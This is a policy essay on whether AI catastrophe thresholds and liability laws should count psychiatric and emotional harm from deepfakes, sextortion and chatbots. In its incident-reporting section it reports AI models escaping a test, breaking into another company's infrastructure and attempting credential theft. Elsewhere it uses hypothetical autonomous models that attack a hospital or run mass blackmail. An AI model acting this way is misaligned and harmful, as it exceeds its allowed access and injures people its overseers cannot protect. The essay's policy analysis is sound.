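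Defenders of the existing thresholds can reply that lawmakers used a billion dollars of damage as a rough sign that something essential had failed, such as a power grid or a payment network, and were not ranking harms by severity. Investigators can also check such damage. This explains why lawmakers chose property, but not why the insured data centre should count when no one else noticed the loss, or why a law that can allow some imprecision about disruption should ignore thousands of serious illnesses.

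A related complaint is that such thresholds favour financial losses over other harms. If an attack ruined 2,000 homes worth $600,000 each, the $1.2 billion loss would cross California's threshold. If the homes were worth $100,000 each, the $200 million loss would fall far short, although just as many families would be homeless. The same bias affects deepfakes, since a celebrity may be able to claim that her likeness is valuable property and a schoolgirl cannot.

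The complaint is right that the monetary half of the threshold is biased toward the rich, but the other half counts rich and poor people's deaths equally. People who object to the bias therefore have more reason to add psychiatric injuries to the casualty count than to add a dollar value for distress to the monetary damage.

### Harm to women and girls

Several sources show that sexual deepfakes mostly depict women and girls. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined more than 2,000 downloadable deepfake models in detail and found that 96% targeted women. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-generated images that the IWF assessed in 2025. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cites a study in which 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps specialised in undressing women. The report itself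 adds that abusers use sexual deepfakes against their partners, again mostly women, and that schools have reported pupils making them of female classmates.

These figures describe tools and images, so they do not give the share of victims who are female. But different kinds of evidence show the same imbalance, so it is hardly in doubt.

Supporters of inclusion argue that a definition of catastrophe that excludes humiliation has an unequal effect, even though it doesn't mention sex, because women suffer this harm far more often than men. They can add that courts have a history of discounting this kind of harm. The claimants who lost in the Californian cases *Amaya* and *Thing* were both mothers of injured children. Sexual extortion could produce a similar imbalance. The victims in the known suicides after extortion for money are teenage boys, and existing thresholds would count each death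 but not the humiliation of a girl who survives.

An unequal effect does not by itself show that a rule is wrong. A law against biological weapons can be sensible even if it does nothing about domestic violence. The evidence does show that women and girls need effective protection from deepfakes, though a separate law might provide it better. It also makes their exclusion from a catastrophe law harder to dismiss as a technical detail. A legislature that relies on other laws to protect them should first make sure that those laws exist and work.

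### How far the meaning of "safety" should stretch

People who want a wider definition often point out that the definition of safety has widened before. Engineers once assessed risks to people and property, and later added damage to the environment. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". It also makes it a crime to send a message known to be false, without reasonable excuse, in order to cause non-trivial harm of either kind. Fearnley and colleagues treat the regulation of social media as a precedent for AI.

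The British precedent is only partly useful here, because Britain regulated online services and particular kinds of communication and did not need to add up psychological harm to see whether it crossed a threshold. Fearnley and colleagues also cite the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm", but they quote the 2021 proposal, and the final act refers to "significant harm".

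*Risk of What?* would add psychological harm to safety assessments, and it traces that harm to three sources: abusive chatbot output, manipulation, and burnout among workers whose jobs AI has changed. It illustrates burnout with Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients for Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians may be left with only the difficult ones and burn out sooner. The paper leaves out systemic harms, such as discrimination, because these are often indirect, slow and impossible to identify by testing a model's output.

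To show how an assessment might work, they draw a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool in safety engineering. The unwanted event, in this case a chatbot producing abusive text, goes in the middle. Its causes, such as poor monitoring, go on the left, along with measures that might prevent the event, such as testing the model with hostile prompts. Its consequences, from minor to major psychological harm, go on the right, along with measures that might limit them, such as a cap on how long a user can chat.

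The definition of psychological harm is the weakest step in Fearnley and colleagues' argument. It covers any emotional or mental suffering or distress, including passing frustration. They reject a stricter test, such as a diagnosis, because it would exclude much of what users experience. They expect the idea of acceptable risk to screen out minor distress, since a system can be safe even if it sometimes annoys people. But they do not explain how severe or how common distress must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. An engineer can judge that case by case, but a catastrophic threshold adds up everything the law counts as harm. Legislators who borrowed this definition would therefore count passing frustration toward the threshold.

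The paper's distinction between psychological and systemic harm is also unclear. The clinicians' burnout would result from how a hospital divides its work, it would develop slowly, and testing what Dora tells patients would not reveal it. The paper excludes systemic harm for much the same reasons.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep to describe how the meaning of "safety" has changed. A concept creeps vertically when people apply it to milder cases, and horizontally when they apply it to new kinds of cases. In the 1970s, for example, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread to single or unintentional acts (vertical creep) and to workplaces and the internet (horizontal creep).

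According to Fearnley and Habli, the concept of AI safety has gradually expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to include everyday emotional wellbeing. They see benefits, such as fuller risk assessments and pressure on developers to state which harms they mean. They also see drawbacks, including disputes between groups of researchers and the danger that "safety" will come to mean almost nothing. They take no position on whether the change is good overall.

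This account weakens one argument for a narrow law. If extinction is a recent addition to the meaning of "safety," supporters of a narrow law can't defend its focus on extreme AI disasters just by appealing to the word's traditional meaning. They need to show that the focus is useful.

The paper's weakest step is its account of what safety science traditionally covered. Fearnley and Habli write that the field already included severe psychological injury, including trauma and burnout. Months earlier, in *Risk of What?*, they and their colleagues had described the tradition as physical and presented burnout as a harm that AI safety needed to add. If that earlier description is right, counting psychiatric injury in a safety law would add a new kind of harm, but if the later one is right, only milder distress would be new. The paper supports its history mainly with selected quotations and definitions,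 which cannot establish whether most safety engineers included psychological injury.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, want to go further than either paper. They define affective harm to include any effect of an AI system that sets back a person's wellbeing or undermines control over their own emotional life, whether or not the person recognises it as harmful. They describe three types:

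- self-alienation, in which long use of a system gradually reshapes what a person feels and cares about
- unfairness, as when a system reads anger into the faces or words of one racial group more than another
- relational harm, in which an AI companion displaces human relationships or makes them harder to sustain

Much of this harm builds up over weeks or months, so tests of single answers will miss it. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 391,000 messages in which over 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. All the users in that analysis had bad outcomes, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations. Ifländer and colleagues conclude that extending existing safety frameworks will not work and that affective harm needs its own frameworks.

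The hardest step to accept is that a person can be harmed without recognising it. This is sometimes true, for example when a controlling partner persuades a woman that she does not need friends. But someone whose feelings have changed after a year with a chatbot may instead have grown up, recovered from a loss or changed her mind. To call the change a harm, a court would need to know what she would have felt without the chatbot and why those feelings were more truly hers. Ifländer and colleagues accept that nobody yet has the measurements this would require.

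Their theory also fits badly with a catastrophic threshold, which adds up harms to individuals, because they regard harms to groups and societies as different in kind from that sum. Their argument for dedicated rules therefore supports writing a separate law. It also has little bearing on deepfakes and blackmail, because it concerns people who use AI systems or have relationships with those users.

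### Three Mile Island and the fear of an accident

None of the three papers gives a legislature a precise test for which emotional harm should count. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983) offers one possible test, based on the cause of the harm.

When one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a serious accident in March 1979, the other was shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to stay shut until a hearing. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that restarting it would cause severe psychological harm, along with physical symptoms such as rashes and aggravated ulcers. The residents claimed that the restart itself would revive the trauma of the accident. Dougherty (1983), in *The Application of NEPA to Agency Actions Affecting Human Health*, stresses that this was more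 than the ordinary fear of living near a reactor.

PANE wanted the commission to study this harm under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major decisions. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that agencies must consider effects on health, which includes psychological health. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision.

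The justices did not exclude psychological harm as such, and all parties accepted that health could include it. The justices based their decision on the chain of causes. Restarting the reactor would create a risk of an accident, residents would perceive the risk, and the perception would make them ill. NEPA required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the harm and a change in the physical environment, and a risk is not a physical change. The court added that the effects of an actual accident would be "an entirely different case". Justice Brennan wrote separately that psychological injuries could certainly count under the act, for instance those from the direct sensory impact of a change in the environment. *Psychological harm after PANE*, a later article, concludes that agencies must generally still consider such effects.

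The court also reasoned that agencies would have to develop psychiatric expertise they did not otherwise need, and would struggle to separate real illness from opposition to a policy. It did not matter how severe the harm was, because "the gravity of harm does not change its character." The opinion gives the example of strict federal rules that force hospitals to close. Many patients might die, but NEPA would not require a study of their deaths because they would not be environmental effects.

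This supports the idea that a law can exclude even terrible harms if they fall outside its subject. But the justices were interpreting the subject Congress had chosen, and they left Congress free to give agencies broader instructions, so the case does not show what a legislature should choose for AI.

Its distinction between an event and the fear of an event is still useful. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself online is suffering from something that has happened, so her harm could count. Someone who lies awake worrying that AI might destroy humanity, or that a classmate might one day fake a picture of her, is suffering from a perceived risk. Such fears are very common and politically charged, and excluding them from the total would prevent companies from crossing a threshold merely because the public was afraid of their products.

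Blackmail is a harder case because the victim fears the publication of an image, which may not have happened yet. But the criminal has threatened her personally, and that threat is an event, whereas PANE's members feared an accident that nobody was threatening to cause. Requiring an event would not exclude users who grieve over a retired chatbot, since the retirement happened. To exclude them, the law would still have to require a diagnosis or wrongful conduct.

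Lawyers also disagree about how well a causal test can work. Dougherty warned that the court's test was as vague as the tort rule it resembled. NEPA imposes only a duty to study environmental effects. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven Counties Opinion* (2025), which discusses a later NEPA case, points out that tort law, which makes people pay, still sometimes holds them responsible for what others do next. A much less burdensome duty could reasonably follow the chain of causes further. By this reasoning, a planning law like SB 53 could cover more remote emotional harm than a law that makes developers pay. The Supreme Court cautioned in 1983 that the limits for tort suits and environmental studies need not match.

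In the later case, decided in May 2025, the court held that agencies deserve "substantial deference" in deciding what an environmental study covers, as Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains. A legislature could give an AI regulator similar freedom to decide which psychological effects are closely enough linked to a model to deserve study. The regulator could then improve its criteria with experience, but it would also have the open-ended power that supporters of a narrow law fear most.

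### Sixty deaths and a million humiliations

Suppose two autonomous frontier models each cause harm in a single night. One attacks a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The other makes sexual deepfakes of a million people and sends them to the victims' families and employers. Even if the two events caused the same total suffering, California's law would count only the first as a catastrophe, unless the deepfakes led to enough deaths, serious injuries or lost property.

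The events are not equally bad just because the suffering is equal. The 60 patients also lose the rest of their lives, which is a loss even if they die painlessly. A fairer comparison would match the total harm, and quality-adjusted life years offer a rough way to do it. If each patient would have lived another 40 years in full health, the loss is

60 × 40 = 2,400 years

That is about 21 hours for each of a million people. The humiliations would do as much harm as the deaths if they lowered each victim's quality of life by a tenth for about nine days.

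Nine days is short for this kind of humiliation. If the same loss of quality lasted six months, the total would be 50,000 years, about 20 times the loss from the deaths. Someone who thinks only totals matter must then conclude that the night of deepfakes was by far the greater catastrophe, which many people will find hard to believe.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon used a well-known example to argue that small harms to many people do not add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. A technician in a television station is trapped and receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Scanlon thought we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

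Having your employer receive a sexual deepfake of you is much worse than missing part of a football match, but far less bad than dying. Whether a million such harms can outweigh 60 deaths depends on how close in seriousness two harms must be before the number of victims matters, and philosophers disagree about that.

The difficulty mostly disappears if fewer people suffer more. Suppose the deepfakes leave 1,000 people so ill that each loses the equivalent of 2.4 years of full health, for example by living at half their usual quality of life for almost five years. The total is again 2,400 years. Each victim is harmed as seriously as many people with lasting physical injuries, whom California already counts. It is hard to see why a law should count someone with a permanently damaged hand but not someone who cannot leave her house for five years.

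Legislators might still give priority to the deaths because they are irreversible. A court can order somebody to take down images and compensate the people in them, though it cannot make viewers forget. Mass humiliation also usually builds up slowly enough for a government to respond after the first few thousand victims, whereas deaths in a single disaster come without that warning. This second reason applies much better to the deepfake website than to an autonomous attack, because the imagined night of deepfakes would also come without warning.

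Giving deaths priority also doesn't mean ignoring other harms. If a developer had time to fix only one of the two faults before releasing its model, most people would want it to protect the hospital, where 60 people could die. But they would expect it to fix both if it had time.

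## Covering emotional harm by other rules

People who want a narrow catastrophe law usually say that other laws should protect the victims of deepfakes, blackmail and harmful chatbots. One advantage of an ordinary lawsuit over a threshold is that a court can hear one victim's case without adding up anyone else's suffering, so a developer's legal position does not change completely because one more person falls ill. But the victim has to find someone to sue who has enough money to pay her, and several of the laws that would give her a claim are still bills.

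### Liability without a threshold

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Existing law is a weak basis for this approach. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

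Courts have started to apply product liability law to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with product liability claims against Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. That case involved a death, however, and courts still limit claims by victims whose only injury is emotional.

The AI LEAD Act would remove most of those limits. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 30 September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker.

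The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats every AI system as a product and sets no minimum for computing power, revenue or number of victims. Its definition of harm includes property damage, physical injury, illness, death, and financial and reputational injury. It also includes "mental or psychological anguish, emotional distress, or distortion of a person's behavior", followed by a condition that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive. Grammatically, that condition could apply to all three or only to distorted behaviour. In the second case, a victim could recover damages for distress of any severity.

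Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue a developer or deployer in federal court. A claimant could argue that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings or broke an express promise about it. She could also argue that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, which would make the developer strictly liable, including for reasonably foreseeable misuse. She would not have to be a customer, so a woman who has never used an image generator could sue over a deepfake somebody else made with it.

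The requirement to prove carelessness or a defect would exclude many of the trivial claims that such a wide definition of harm seems to invite. To prove that a design is defective, the claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A deepfake victim could point to a filter that blocks sexual images of real people. If the app's only purpose is to make fake nude images of people, a court could find its design "manifestly unreasonable", and the victim would not need to propose an alternative. Someone grieving over a retired chatbot would have a much weaker case, because the bill covers harm from the use of a product and not from its withdrawal.

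The bill's protection for lawful but upsetting content is less clear. Its findings state that it sets rules for products without affecting expressive speech, but its definition of harm does not rule out a lawsuit by a reader over a distressing story.

Its definition of "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer is liable like a developer if he intentionally misuses the system contrary to its intended use. A man who misuses an ordinary image generator to make a fake nude of a colleague would therefore be liable. Oddly, he would not be liable under this rule if he used an app made for that purpose, because he would not be misusing it. The colleague would have to sue the maker or sue him under another law.

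As of 3 August, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as introduced. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn used Durbin's ideas in the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released on 18 March 2026. The draft would let users or the government sue over mental anguish as well as death, illness, property damage and financial injury, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) also lists reputational injury. Developers would face claims for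 negligence, strict liability and broken warranties. Deployers would be liable in the same way if they substantially modified a product or intentionally misused it.

The PYMNTS account suggests that only users could sue under that part of the draft. If so, most people shown in deepfakes would have no claim under it. Another part might help them by giving everyone a federal property right in their voice and likeness, with statutory damages of up to $750,000 for each work containing an unauthorised replica. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post, two years after enactment. That would expose platforms to suits over deepfakes and much else, so a victim's right to sue would depend on Congress settling a much larger dispute over platform liability. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft by 20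 March.

A third federal proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, concerns AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, Targeted News Service reported. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reported.

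The automated blackmail system is very close to what Trahan's draft describes, because it is an agent that harms people who never agreed to deal with it. The deepfake website fits poorly, because a tool that makes one image when a user asks for it is hardly acting as an agent. News accounts of the draft refer to "harm" without specifying a kind, so whether a victim could recover for fear alone would depend on how a formal bill defined the word.

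The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which the Future of Life Institute proposed for the states, mentions "severe psychological harm" but does not compensate it. A model counts as a frontier model if it could cause such harm, or certain other serious harms, when operating without meaningful human control. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court must also consider whether its developer tested for the capacity to cause such harm. The institute left the phrase out of the ARCH Act, its bill on catastrophes.

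But the bill makes frontier models products under a state's existing liability law without listing the harms for which a victim can recover, and that law often requires a physical injury or damaged property. A victim with only a psychiatric injury might prove that the developer should have tested for exactly what happened to her and still lose. Where state law does allow a claim, she could sue the developer, a distributor or a deployer, and collect the whole sum from any of them whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A state legislature would still have to adopt the bill, and it could add psychiatric injury to the harms that count.

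### Deepfake laws and companion-chatbot laws

Laws written for a single kind of harm have made more progress. The federal Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-made one. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it. The act expressly counts psychological harm, and a single victim is enough. It also makes it a crime to threaten to publish such images in order to extort or intimidate, which describes the blackmail system well.

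The Take It Down Act requires online platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The act requires nothing of a model's developer, and it covers publishing an image but not making one. If a deepfake website sends each picture only to the user who ordered it, nobody breaks this law until somebody posts the picture or threatens to. Representative Nancy Mace's Protect Victims of Digital Exploitation and Manipulation Act would also prohibit production, but it had not advanced beyond introduction by August, according to Steptoe.

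The DEFIANCE Act would fill part of this gap. Victims could sue anyone who knowingly makes, shares or requests a sexual deepfake of them without consent, or who keeps one intending to share it, as Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* explains. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Victims would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later, and could ask to use a pseudonym.

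Every user of the deepfake website has requested and received an image, so every user could be a defendant. The website's operator might be one too, since its computers make the images and it can hardly believe that all 10,000 people consented. The developer of the underlying model is a much less likely defendant, because it usually knows nothing about any particular image. A company that runs its own model and posts the results under its own account, as xAI did with Grok, would find it harder to claim that it didn't know. The House has not yet voted on the bill.

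California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, operators must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

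SB 243 applies to whoever makes the companion chatbot available to users. If a start-up builds a companion on another company's model, the start-up is responsible, not the model's developer, unless the developer also operates the chatbot. The law does almost nothing for victims of deepfakes or blackmail, who may never have talked to a chatbot.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill for the states, would go further on both points. It defines harm to include psychological and emotional harm, and "developer" to include a company that trains a chatbot's underlying model. Developers and operators would be liable for any actual injury their chatbot caused a user, even if they were not at fault. Before release, an independent evaluator chosen by the state would have to test the chatbot for risks such as suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and emotional dependency.

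The same bill also deals with scale without a threshold. Each minor affected by a violation in the chatbot's design would count as a separate violation, so a company could not avoid the rule by staying just below a limit. The penalty would be at least $50,000 for each child materially harmed. A design violation that materially harmed the mental health of 500 children would therefore carry penalties of at least $25 million. However, the bill applies only to chatbots, and its liability without fault covers only harm to their users.

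In Congress, the House passed the KIDS Act on 29 June, a package that would require chatbots to identify themselves to minors as non-human. A Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, would require companies to stop companion chatbots from creating emotional dependency in minors, Steptoe reports.

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-made sexual images of children, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, for which fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator can enforce the ban without a victim who is willing to sue and without deciding how much anyone has suffered.

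Whether the ban covers a model's developer depends on what the developer supplies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the AI Act distinguishes a model, essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, a working product built around a model. The prohibitions apply to those who put AI systems on the market, put them into service or use them, so they cover a company that offers its own image generator to the public. If a developer only publishes weights and someone else turns them into a nudification app, the developer has a better argument that it supplied no system.

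### A headcount of psychiatric injuries

Legislators who doubt that these rules are enough could change the threshold instead. They could, for example, count diagnosed psychiatric injuries separately from deaths and physical injuries, so that psychiatric injuries could have a higher threshold. A statute could borrow the test of medically recognised damage from the EU's directive on defective products and require that the model materially contributed to each injury.

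How the limit combines with the aggregation rule matters more than the number itself. Suppose the blackmail system, like the deepfake website in the earlier example, had 10,000 victims, 500 of whom developed a psychiatric injury. With a limit of 50 injuries and California's requirement of a single incident, the blackmail campaign would probably count and the website would not. If the law also added up a tool's separate victims over a year, the website would count too, but so might every popular image generator. Raising the limit to 5,000 would exclude most of them, because at the same 5% injury rate a tool would need 100,000 victims to reach it.

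A legislature could therefore reasonably choose a low limit for single incidents, since a high one would rarely apply, or a high limit for twelve-month totals, since a low one would overwhelm the agency that receives the reports. Either choice suits a law that requires developers to plan, but not a liability shield like Illinois SB 3444.

### A lower tier for reports

Another design would leave the catastrophic threshold unchanged and add a lower one that only requires a report. The European Union already does something similar by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office. These include incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one person's death or to serious harm to one person's health.

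The AI Act does not mention mental health in that definition, but "health" has no qualifier and can naturally include psychiatric illness. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explicitly includes mental health in its timetable, which allows 15 days for an initial report of serious harm to a person's health. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has indicated that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it. Humiliation without illness is a harder case, but it might qualify under another part of the AI Act's definition, which covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A breach of the nudification ban could arguably be one.

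The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the duty works well for general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. Its uncertain scope may already have affected what companies report. OpenAI told the AI Office in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and broken into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public library of software packages and some tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. Attacks on computers like these leave records, but a developer would find it much harder to notice that a user had become seriously ill after months of conversation with its model.

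California's governor has asked officials, by executive order, to recommend a new definition of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI proposes including any single death or serious injury to which a model materially contributes, provided it falls within a category such as weapons, loss of control, or cyberattacks and other crimes that a model commits autonomously. Under this rule, one suicide caused by the blackmail system would have to be reported. A psychiatric injury would have to be reported only if "serious injury" includes it, which the proposal would leave unresolved. The rule would normally not cover the website, because its users direct every image.

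The institute also wants developers to report anything else they believe bears materially on public safety or public health. A developer might report an outbreak of delusions among its users under this clause, but it would not have to if it did not think the matter important. The clause is therefore a poor guarantee for victims whose suffering the developer underestimates. A better draft would list diagnosed psychiatric injury and set the number of cases that requires a report. Ten might be sensible, because a false alarm would mean only some paperwork for the developer.

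A legislature can also address a second kind of risk alongside catastrophic risk. Utah's House Bill 286 (2026) would have required large frontier developers to publish a child protection plan as well as a public safety plan. The White House opposed the bill, and it did not pass before the session ended. Its design is still useful because the two plans can define harm differently. A developer can study how its chatbot affects distressed teenagers without anyone having to decide how many harmed teenagers would count as a catastrophe. However, a child protection plan would not cover adults, who could be most of the people in the deepfake examples.

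### Emotional harm that accompanies another harm

A third design would count emotional harm only when it accompanies death, physical injury or extortion, much as tort law compensates people for the distress that comes with a broken leg. It would exclude distress caused by satire or fiction, and grief over retired chatbots. It would also fit SB 53's list of crimes, which includes extortion.

The drafters would have to decide whether "accompanies" applies to the event or to each victim. If one death or payment in an event allowed everyone's distress to count, the rule would repeat an oddity of SB 1047, under which a single $100 payment might have made $500 million of distress relevant. If each victim had to suffer both harms, the rule would be more principled but would sometimes exclude the wrong people. The 60 survivors of a chemical attack who have post-traumatic stress disorder but no lasting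 physical injury would not count, although they lived through the kind of event the law is meant to prevent.

Extortion works better as a condition because the threat itself is the accompanying wrong. All 10,000 people whom the blackmail system threatened would qualify, whether or not they paid, but the 10,000 people on the deepfake website would not, even if many of them suffered just as much. That difference is hard to defend as a judgement about suffering, though it is defensible in a law about what models do by themselves, since the blackmail system makes the threats itself and the website follows its users' instructions.

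This condition determines whose distress can count, but the law would still need to assign that distress a monetary value or require a diagnosis. The most workable combination would count diagnosed psychiatric injuries among people whom a model had threatened or physically endangered.

### The deepfake website and the blackmail system

The table shows how each option would apply to the two examples if a frontier model did the work in both and any bills became law as their sponsors drafted them.

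| Rule | Does it reach the model's developer? | Deepfake website | Blackmail system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, if the model was defective or its developer careless | Victims can sue over distress | Victims can sue over distress |
| Trump America AI Act | Yes | Probably, at least through the right in a person's likeness | Probably, for the images |
| CLAIM Act | Yes, for agents | Probably not | Yes, if "harm" includes distress |
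| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Yes | Depends on state law | Depends on state law, except for deaths and physical injuries |
| Take It Down Act | No | Only when someone publishes an image or threatens to | Punishes the threats and the publication |
| DEFIANCE Act | Rarely | Users, and perhaps the operator | The criminal |
| SB 243 | Only if it operates a companion chatbot | No | No |
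| EU nudification ban | Yes, if it supplies the system | Yes | Probably the image-making, but not the threats |
| Headcount of psychiatric injuries | Yes | Only if the law adds up separate incidents | Yes, if the limit is below 500 |
| Lower tier for reports | Yes | Yes, if it covers tools that users direct | Yes |
| Emotional harm alongside extortion | Yes | No | Yes, subject to the limit |

The deepfake website is the better case for leaving emotional harm to other laws. The DEFIANCE Act and the EU ban both directly address what the website does, regardless of the number of victims. The argument for changing a threshold is stronger for the blackmail system, because a single model harms thousands of people and the only human who chose to harm them may be impossible to find.

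### Open models, anonymous users and insolvent defendants

Someone who runs an open model on his own computer can make a deepfake without any company knowing. The victim can then sue only him or the developer that published the weights. Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer is not strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it. Tens of thousands of deepfake models have already been published, so the developer of an open image model would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have anticipated such a change.

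The Future of Life Institute bill says more explicitly that a developer remains responsible for changes it knew or should have known the release would make possible. But the bill covers only models that can handle at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, so it probably wouldn't cover a plain image generator. Extending the rule to such generators would help victims but discourage open release.

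Laws that depend on suing or prosecuting users are hard to enforce when those users are anonymous. The DEFIANCE Act's ten-year limit for filing suit helps, because a victim may need years to learn who made an image, and a court can order a website to hand over its records. It does not help if the website kept no records or operates from a country that ignores the order. The main strength of the Take It Down Act is that platforms can remove an image without knowing who made it. Removal comes too late for a victim whose employer has already seen the image, however, and it does not affect copies in private messages.

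When nobody can find the blackmailer, victims will want the developer to pay the blackmailer's share of the damages, and the liability bills differ on whether it must. The AI LEAD Act would hold each wrongdoer responsible only for the portion of the harm it caused, so the blackmailer's portion might go unpaid. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let victims collect everything from the developer if its defective model was a proximate cause of the harm, and leave the developer to pursue the blackmailer. The second rule is much better for victims but harsher on a developer whose mistake was small compared with the blackmailer's crime.

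Even a victim who wins in court may collect little if the defendant is insolvent. If each of the website's 10,000 victims won $150,000 from its operator under the DEFIANCE Act, the operator would owe $1.5 billion, and a small company running a cheap app would have almost none of it. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this problem by letting a court hold a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or outside the court's reach. That makes sense for a large business that built its service on a bankrupt start-up's model. But "deployer" includes personal users, so an ordinary customer could also be liable for the start-up's faults. Congress could limit the rule to commercial deployers or require developers to carry insurance.

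Most of these rules also apply only after someone has been harmed. A developer that fears lawsuits may test its model more carefully, but it does not have to publish the results or report them to the state. In California, SB 53 imposes those duties only for risks that could reach its threshold. A large developer can therefore release a model capable of automated blackmail without assessing that danger under the act, unless a single blackmail campaign could cause enough harm to reach the threshold.
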